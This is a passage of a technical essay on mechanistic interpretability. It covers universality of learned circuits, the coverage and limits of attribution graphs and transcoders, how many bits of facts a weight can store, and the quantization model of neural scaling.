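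A group has several basic representations, which use matrices of different sizes, and a network can use one or more of them. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the rest left the loss unchanged. The input weight tables could have spanned 120 independent directions but spanned only 17, so knowing the algorithm allows a much shorter description of them.

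Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis for seven groups, two architectures and four seeds. Every network appeared to follow the same algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Simpler representations were more common, but not reliably. They concluded that weak but not strong universality holds for these tasks.

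Even the shared algorithm is disputed. A later team analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that they sort the group's elements into equal-sized classes called cosets, rather than multiplying matrices.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by n, has produced a longer dispute. Adding hours on a clock face is modular addition with n = 12, so 7 + 8 gives 3. The first researchers to reverse-engineer a transformer trained on this task found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240, so their sum is 450 degrees, the same direction as 90, or 3 o'clock. This mechanism became known as the "clock" circuit.

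Other researchers then found a "pizza" circuit, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, half of 450, and later steps can compute the answer from it. Training settings affected which circuit formed, and some networks contained both. By this point the case for universality looked weak, since networks seemed to learn different methods even for addition.

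In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers evenly spaced around the circle. Neurons with different spacings respond to different sets, and the correct answer is the one where the sets overlap.

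Their model of a neuron is very short. The weight from the number i to the neuron is

cos(2πf(i − s)/n)

where f is the frequency (how many times the wave repeats around the circle) and s is a shift. The weights from the other input and to the outputs have the same form. For n = 113, four numbers stand in for 3 × 113 = 339 effective weights: one frequency, two shifts and an overall strength. After the researchers renumbered the inputs to give every neuron a frequency of 1, neurons from clock, pizza and simpler networks traced the same kind of curve.

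McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few frequencies. If it picks m of them at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Making n ten times larger adds only about two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

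How similar two of these networks are depends on the level of description. They use the same abstract algorithm, but their weights differ throughout. They also use different frequencies, though specifying which six of the 56 possible frequencies a network uses takes only about 25 bits, plus the bits needed for its neurons' shifts. Weak universality can therefore be nearly as useful for compression as strong universality, if the algorithm leaves few details to specify for each network.

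However, agreement between networks is easier to find when the descriptions are more abstract. "It adds the numbers" is true of every network that solves the task, but knowing this barely shortens a description of its weights. The remainder algorithm is more informative because it specifies the form of the weights and predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Nobody has a comparable formula for most parts of a language model.

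Induction circuits may also vary in this way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a simplified three-layer transformer in which three circuits could perform induction. The starting weights determined which one the transformer learned.

### When induction heads form

If separately trained networks share a part, something they have in common must produce it. For induction heads, researchers have begun to identify what that is. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (how many stretches of text the model sees per update) and the context size C (how many tokens each stretch contains). Induction heads appeared after about

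N = 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences per update, it gives about 400 million tokens but only 780 updates. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The data also affect which parts a network learns. Induction heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, and they were weaker when fewer stretches of text contained repeated pairs of tokens. In artificial text, how often pairs recurred and how reliably the same token followed largely determined whether induction heads formed.

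Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to particular training samples by estimating how strongly each sample affected a head's weights. The most influential samples were often repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. They then retrained Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in every case, so they depend more on a general property of the text than on particular documents.

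Weaker evidence suggests that the architecture determines where induction heads form. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) examined a 24-layer model with latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed record. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, whereas ordinary transformers often have them in several layers. They suggest that sharing the record makes it efficient to keep the heads together. But they trained only one model, with no ordinary transformer for comparison, and the heads' induction scores were low, between 0.19 and 0.25.

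### Recurring parts as a prediction of the recipe view

These studies create a difficulty for anyone who cites recurring parts against Lillicrap and Kording. If the same part forms wherever the data, objective and architecture match, a defender of the recipe view can reply that the view predicts this. Induction heads, for example, would form because text repeats itself, copying helps a model predict the next token, and attention makes copying easy. On this account, a catalogue of recurring parts only lists the consequences of the recipe, and the recipe is still the shorter description.

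Studies of other training details support this reply. Bali and colleagues found that adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, made attention heads substantially more similar across seeds. Shi and colleagues proved for two simple models that the training procedure or the objective determines which similarity tests separately trained networks pass, although some of their predictions failed for more realistic networks.

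One objection is that the recipe leaves out the data, and induction heads need text with repeated pairs. This is less of a problem for recurring parts than for whole networks. No particular documents seem necessary, so a defender of the recipe view could add a sentence about repetition to the recipe, rather than terabytes of text.

A better objection is that the recipe view predicts that some parts will recur, but not which ones. Researchers came across high-low frequency detectors by looking at neurons, rather than deriving them from an image network's code and objective. They later found these detectors, like curve detectors, in other architectures. The equation for induction heads has the same limitation. It predicts when a certain score will rise, but Olsson and colleagues had to know what induction heads do before they could define the score.

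A few real derivations exist. Muşat and colleagues proved a result about induction in a simplified transformer. For modular addition, theorists proved that one simple kind of network separates right from wrong answers most clearly when it uses every frequency. Both proofs came after other researchers had discovered the mechanisms by examining trained networks. More derivations may follow, and one that predicted a part before anyone had seen it would greatly strengthen the recipe view.

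Networks trained with the same recipe also differ, because the recipe does not determine which frequencies a network uses to add, which representations it learns, or which of three circuits it uses for induction. The recipe and the random seed together determine all of these, but the only known way to find them from the seed is to run the training and look at the result, whereas a catalogue can state them directly.

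Recurrence is also not strong evidence for the recipe view, because the view fits either result. If networks share parts, the recipe produced them, and if they don't, the recipe is all they have in common. Both results are reasons to describe the recipe instead of the network.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. The training recipe and the data explain why a part forms, and a description of the part explains what it does. Similarly, natural selection explains why eyes evolved many times, but a biologist still has to describe the lens to explain what it does. Recurrence supports both explanations, because a part that forms from many different sets of starting weights contains little information specific to any one set.

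They conflict only over the stronger claim that a trained network has no short description except its training recipe. Neurons in small networks that add are a good counterexample, because four numbers describe a neuron's hundreds of weights without reference to training. For large networks, finding the same part in networks trained from different seeds cannot settle the question, because a part may recur in every network and still make up very little of each one.

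## How much of a network the known parts cover

Recurring parts can shorten the description of only the portion of a network they cover. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most research in the field addresses only fragments of the task of reverse-engineering a network. How large these fragments look depends on the total they are compared with.

### Four totals

Coverage can mean a share of any of these:

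- **Components named:** the neurons, attention heads or dictionary entries to which researchers have assigned a role.
- **Weights accounted for:** the network's numbers that the known parts reproduce.
- **Behaviours explained:** the tasks or prompts for which researchers can say how the network reaches its answer.
- **Performance kept:** how well the network still works after researchers remove everything they can't explain.

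The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small scores very differently on the four measures. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's total but hold only about 5.1 million of its 124 million weights, or 4%. Even 4% overstates how much is known, because knowing a head's role does not tell us its weights. The circuit explains one task out of thousands. It accounts for most of the model's performance on that task, so it scores well on performance kept when the model is tested on nothing else.

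The share of components also depends on what counts as a component. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Circuits of roughly 100 dictionary entries explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. A full description that uses the dictionary entries would also have to include the dictionary itself.

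### Attribution graphs

The fullest evidence about behaviours comes from attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping every layer of neurons for a cross-layer transcoder and leaving attention as it is. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, and the transcoder left about 11.5% of the neuron layers' output unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with three times as many entries left 21.7% unexplained, so the match rate could well be lower.

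To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. It reuses the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and adds an error term at every layer and token to correct for whatever the transcoder missed. Its output therefore matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence of coverage, because the error terms would guarantee a match even with a bad transcoder.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one entry on another is a simple product. If entry s has activation a(s), and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t, the link between them is

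A(s→t) = a(s) w(s→t)

The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active entries, the error terms and the output with these links. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to an error term cannot trace it any further.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through known parts. Both start by dividing the size of each link into a node by the total for that node, so that the shares add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score follows every path back to its origin. If Â is the table of shares, then

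B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

replacement score = Σ B(output, e), summed over all the prompt's tokens e

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and never passes through an error term. If error terms supply 20% of the input at every step, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the paths are, but the replacement score for three-step paths is 0.8³, or about 0.51. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, simplified graphs for two questions about capitals averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

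### From the full graph to an explanation

A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and normally keep those responsible for about 80% of it. They then discard minor links in the same way, which typically leaves about one link in 500. Pruned nodes count as errors, so the completeness score falls as the graph shrinks. For one prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, the trade-off was:

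| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues publish are simpler still, because the researchers group similar entries by hand and leave out those with an obvious role, such as registering that a prompt is about arithmetic. The model needs the omitted entries, but they don't explain how it produces a particular number. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for.

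Lindsey and colleagues roughly judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A failure can be hard to interpret. For example, the team found entries for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right entries, or the model may not have planned.

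Explaining a quarter of prompts is also different from explaining a quarter of behaviours. In a 2025 review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because related prompts may use different entries. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no entry was active on all twelve.

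### Replications and better transcoders

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. The review reports that their graphs were generally sensible, with some missing pieces. But in many cases there were too many error terms to trace the important circuits. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for the method, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

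Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, improved the transcoder for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. When they gave each of its 36 layers the same 10 active entries per token, the transcoder left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then fixed only the total of 360 entries, and the division among layers was learned during training. The middle layers received more entries, and the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617, while the completeness score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.902.

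Further gains may require a much larger dictionary. Doubling the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and if that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. Scores can also improve because an explanation gets longer. An older method left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for the equal division, but had a slightly higher replacement score because it used 452 active entries per token instead of 360.

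### What the graphs leave out about attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the matching step that defines an induction head, so the method misses what is probably the best-understood recurring computation in language models.

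The same problem affects behaviours that researchers understand less well. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options. The graph traced the answer "B" to an entry that is active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. They found that this limitation made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

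In principle, attention can be attributed to pairs of entries, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, and several heads may jointly perform one function. The 2025 review mentions an extension of attribution graphs that covers attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when the review was written.

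### Why small gaps compound

A replacement can work well in one layer and still fail when researchers replace every layer at once. Each transcoder is trained on the original model's activations, but in a full replacement it receives activations that earlier transcoders have altered, and it adds its own errors to theirs.

Small errors in each layer can add up quickly. The 18-layer model has 17 layers of neurons to replace. If each replacement independently had a 96% chance of preserving the most likely next token, all 17 together would preserve it about 50% of the time, which matches the observed rate. With 100 such layers, the rate would fall below 2%. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and some may cancel out.

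Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small change inside the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reproduced the activations better.

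Cross-layer transcoders reduce compounding by shortening the paths. For one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For another prompt, the two methods had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78, respectively) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length could explain most of that gap, since using the first prompt's path lengths as exponents gives about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7).

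However, a shorter path may leave out steps that the model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps consisting only of Copenhagen entries. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into entries in the first layer. If the original model does build up the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph scores better partly because it misdescribes how the model works.

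### What average loss can hide

The performance kept is usually averaged over ordinary text, so rare behaviours count for very little. Suppose a model needs some ability on one token in 100,000, and losing that ability raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005 nats. Keeping only the needed weight pieces raised the loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' model by 0.23 nats, as much as losing 4,600 such abilities would.

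Counting components can hide the same kind of gap. The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition make up 0.2% of the neurons in their layer, so someone could explain the other 99.8% without explaining how the model adds. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder entries that match these neurons, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Researchers can find such gaps by testing chosen behaviours, as Adler and colleagues did with induction prompts for GPT-2, but only in the behaviours they think to test. A high average score is therefore weakest as evidence about the rare special cases that Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on.

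### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit for faithfulness, completeness (in a different sense from the score above) and minimality, and these three tests have become standard. Faithfulness scores measure how well a circuit preserves the behaviour on its own. Ameisen and colleagues cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers remove the rest of the network. A circuit that passes one version of the test may therefore fail another.

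Experiments that change a single entry can also be weaker tests than they seem. Suppose a graph shows that entry A excites B, which excites C. If researchers suppress A with attention frozen, B is almost certain to weaken, because the link from A to B comes directly from the weights. Only the effects on C and the output test the graph. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one entry influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The graphs therefore predict effects a few layers later fairly well, but Ameisen and colleagues found them much less reliable over longer distances.

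Even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't identify a unique circuit. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, uses the absolute value of a number as a test case. Two neurons can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network that can also pass x straight through can use one neuron instead:

|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x

The two circuits give the same output for every possible input, so researchers would have to look at the weights or change something inside the circuits to tell them apart.

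Different methods can also give different accounts of real models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. The 2025 review contrasts two accounts of addition. Attribution graphs show lookup-table entries for particular combinations of digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels.

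Coverage is harder to define when a task has several valid circuits. If two circuits with different heads both pass the tests for one task, the share of heads covered depends on which circuit researchers found. Researchers also cannot add the two shares, because each circuit may be a substitute for the other.

### The figures side by side

| Total | Network | Known parts | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
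| Components | InceptionV1 | Neurons understood quite well | About 30% of neurons |
| Components | GPT-2 small | Indirect-object circuit | 18% of heads |
| Components | Mistral-7B | Heads with nearly one role | 0.1% of heads |
| Weights | GPT-2 small | Indirect-object circuit | At most 4% of weights |
| Weights | 1.7-billion-weight models | Induction heads | Under 0.5% of weights |
| Weights | Sparse model of Python code | Weights with a reliable rule | 15% of nonzero weights |
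| Behaviours | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying attribution graphs | About 25% of prompts tried |
| Behaviours | Qwen3-8B | Paths free of error terms | 62% of influence, on 100 prompts |
| Performance | 18-layer model | Transcoder replacing all layers of neurons | Same next token on 50% of prompts |
| Performance | GPT-4 | Dictionary for one layer | 10% of training compute |
| Performance | Four-layer language model | Weight pieces needed per token | 12% of training compute |
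| Performance | Small network for group operations | Two representations | No rise in loss |

Each share is a fraction of a different total, so averaging or ranking them would be meaningless. The table also can't show how coverage changes with network size. The only complete result, in the last row, is for a network that does a single mathematical task. Among language models, replacement scores were about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B but 0.62 for Qwen3-8B. This may mean larger models are harder to explain, but the studies also used different transcoders and prompts.

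The rows for chosen behaviours also can't be used to predict the result for random ones. Wang and colleagues studied a task with a clear right answer, and Lindsey and colleagues picked their own prompts. Zhuo and colleagues sampled their 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B from ordinary data, but kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82%, and where that token was rare and did not appear earlier in the prompt. This filter excludes the model's mistakes and simple copying by induction heads, which the graphs explain badly. It also excludes very easy predictions, which the graphs may explain well, so the score for unfiltered text could be higher or lower than 62%.

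## What the uncovered part consists of

The unexplained part of a network may contain features and circuits that nobody has found yet, or it may contain information that has no shorter form. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) expected mostly the latter. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle could predict the song. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording guessed that what people know about each one takes up possibly megabytes, and certainly more than a few bytes.

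That guess leaves the total very uncertain, since the 30,000 categories would take up 300 kilobytes at ten bytes each and 30 gigabytes at one megabyte each. Some facts about balloons also follow from others. For example, anyone who knows about rubber can work out that a balloon stretches. With language models, researchers can do better than guess, because they can invent the facts themselves and count the bits.

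### Storage capacity in bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a randomly chosen birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), subject (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). Apart from the name, one person therefore takes

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

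The biographies also give the city where each person works, which is always where their employer has its headquarters. A network can use a rule to derive the city from the employer, but it has to store the other facts.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact occurred about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. They could learn to answer questions about the facts, so they had not just memorised sentences.

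At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, while the weights themselves take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the model were full of random facts, any description that preserved them would, with overwhelming likelihood, be at least about an eighth as long as the plain list of weights. Chaitin's limit on proofs doesn't rule out this conclusion, because the conclusion isn't claimed to be certain.

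An ordinary model of that size may hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but models also train on much text that contains little knowledge. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact occurred 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two.

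Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead, which leave a model nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorised is the number of bits the trained model saves when it encodes the data:

memorised = H(x) − H(x | model)

H(x) is the length of the data in bits, and H(x | model) is their length in a code based on the model's predictions. The difference between the two rose as the amount of data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the difference would be about 25 billion bits for a 7-billion-weight model, but the models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights.

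| Source | Data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 occurrences | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 occurrences | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

The last row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which measured a different family of transformers. The constant depends on the set-up, but in each study capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

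Ordinary text gave a different pattern. Once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each sample and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues count as memorised only what a reference model can't also predict, so a widely repeated fact, such as a capital city, counts as generalisation even though it is content rather than general structure. The result is good evidence that large models copy little of their training text word for word, but it doesn't show that they store few facts.

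### Looking up an athlete's sport

Capacity figures don't show how a network stores its facts. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts "basketball". Early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, and five layers of neurons then process the two together. After that, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify the sport. With almost everything else removed, the five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

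The team then tested several ideas about how the layers do this. One was that single neurons each recognise a first name and surname together, but the neurons that contributed to the answer relied on earlier neurons that had already begun to combine the names. Another was that the early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code for later layers to look up. Such a code would contain no information about the sport, yet the sport became steadily easier to read in the layers supposedly producing it. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up.

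They concluded that there may be little to find. A task of pure memorisation has no general features that help, because if it had any, a network could use them to guess the answer for new cases. Each neuron is then only a list of responses to individual people, such as

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

and the network's answer is a sum of such lists. Nothing in between has a meaning of its own, so the only full account of what the layers do is the table of athletes and sports.

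This is a good argument against meaningful intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that the table is long. Storing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits, or about 300 bytes, plus the names. The five layers contain about 260 million weights, but those weights also do many other things, and nobody can separate the part that stores the sports. The team pointed out that 1,500 facts are few compared with about 50,000 neurons, so the data may fit many different mechanisms.

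Most real tables are not pure memorisation either. A surname alone predicts an athlete's sport better than chance. English plurals usually follow a rule, so only exceptions such as "children" need storing. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb", and the better the rules work, the shorter a description can be.

### Writing a fact store by hand

Later work approached the problem from the other side, by building layers that store facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula for one. Fact i links a key vector kᵢ, which might represent a country, to a value vector vᵢ, which might represent its capital. The layer computes

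f(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), where B = Σᵢ vᵢ (Akᵢ ⊙ Gkᵢ)ᵀ

A and G are random matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If x is the key for France, the term for France is large and the others mostly cancel, so the output is closest to the vector for Paris. For F facts, m neurons and vectors of length d that point in random directions, interference from the other facts is at most about √(F log F / (md)). To keep this interference small, the number of weights has to grow slightly faster than the number of facts. No design can do much better, since F facts with V possible answers contain F log₂ V bits.

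This passes Lillicrap and Kording's test for one component, because anyone with the list of facts can write the weights without training, using a short formula that takes the whole list as input. Garcia and colleagues also put such layers into small transformers and changed facts by replacing the entire layer. This worked almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when a tenth of the facts changed.

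They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any layer of this general type is equivalent to a memory built from stored examples. The proof doesn't depend on what the layer has learned, so it can't show that a particular layer in a trained model stores facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them.

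### The power law of skills

Facts are not the only candidates for the uncovered part. It may also contain a great many small skills, each of which matters only occasionally. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn separate units, or "quanta", each of which retrieves a fact or performs a skill. A network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and a larger network learns more of them. The kth most common quantum helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

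p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, the share of the removable loss that remains after n quanta is

Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The model also assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of weights, so the loss should fall with network size at the same rate α. Michaud and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.083 from six Pythia models, excluding a seventh, larger model that did not fit the curve. At that rate, halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.083)).

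They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. Two predictions probably rely on the same quantum if they would change the network's weights in similar directions during training. Grouping 10,000 tokens in this way produced many coherent skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups suggested an α of about 0.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider compatible with 0.083 because the uncertainty is at least 0.2. But the two values have very different consequences:

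| Most common quanta learned | Removable loss left if α = 0.083 | Removable loss left if α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 10% |
| 1 million | 30% | 3% |

A catalogue of the thousand most common skills leaves more than half of the removable loss unexplained if the lower value is right, and a sixth if the higher value is right.

The model may also show why researchers can explain a lot of behaviour but very few weights. In a network with a million quanta, the thousand most common take up 0.1% of the weights but provide 66% of the total improvement from all million if α is 0.083, and 86% if α is 0.24. The other 99.9% of the weights hold rare quanta, and a catalogue that had to list each one separately would grow in proportion to the network.

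### Later tests of the power law

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. In an artificial task made of 500 separate problems, networks learned each problem abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes, so either each prediction uses many quanta or there are no quanta. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a finding that favours quanta, in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

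The theory's other predictions have had mixed results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found the theory useful for explaining why a larger model helps less when there is little new text, since repeating text adds no new rare skills.

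A power law in the loss is also weak evidence for a power law of skills, because other mechanisms produce the same curve. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a toy model that represents many features in m dimensions. When the model represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it represented all of them in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, because the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m. Four families of language models matched the second case. On this account, larger models may be storing the same features with less interference rather than learning more features.

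*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the 1/m rule fails when frequencies drop steeply enough, and that the measurements on language models cover only the final output layer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) mentions another study that found power laws for random walks on graphs, even though the data had no explicit power law. The heavy tail of skills is therefore plausible, but its length is uncertain.

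### Comparison with the rules of Go

The quantization model expresses mathematically Lillicrap and Kording's claim about Go that any small set of rules leaves a lot of room for improvement. But rare rules in Go and rare skills in language modelling matter differently for compression. A Go player who lacks a rare rule may face an opponent who steers the game towards positions that require it. Ordinary text is not chosen to expose a model's weaknesses, so a missing skill increases the loss only as much as its frequency implies.

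Self-play can also generate the tail of Go from the rules of the game, but nothing comparable can generate facts about the world. A tail of language skills may lie in between. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent, and adds that the quanta that researchers discover often don't match interpretable skills. If a rare skill only combines two common ones, it can be described with two 20-bit references to a catalogue of a million entries. An arbitrary fact can't be shortened this way, so the length of the tail matters less than how much of it consists of facts.

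### Machinery and contents

Interpretability researchers can reply that explaining how a table works doesn't require listing its entries. It may be enough to give the table's type, its location and how the network accesses it. In Pythia 2.8B, the table maps athletes' names to sports and is located in a group of early layers. Attention heads in later layers carry the sport from the surname to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) had already traced this kind of flow by changing which positions could attend to which. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case, in which "Michael" and "Jordan" combine into one feature that retrieves several facts about him. An account of a table's type, location and access takes a few hundred bytes, even if the table has a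 million rows.

Several results suggest that the parts of a network that process information compress better than the facts it stores. The clearest evidence comes from looped models, which run the same layers several times instead of having separate weights for each step. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of weights. Both stored about 2 bits of facts per weight, but the looped models were better at a task that required manipulating knowledge. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that looped models nearly match models with separate weights for every layer on artificial reasoning tasks. Repeating layers can therefore replace extra weights for reasoning, but not for storing facts.

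Ordinary models show a similar contrast over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 obscure facts, such as the year a particular museum opened. Storing such a year takes about 9 bits, even if it is known to fall within the last 500 years. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. General benchmark performance per weight had been doubling about every three and a half months, but newer models recalled these facts no better than older ones of the same size. Li chose facts that are hard to derive, so the result doesn't apply to knowledge that follows partly from rules.

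### Removing contents and keeping machinery

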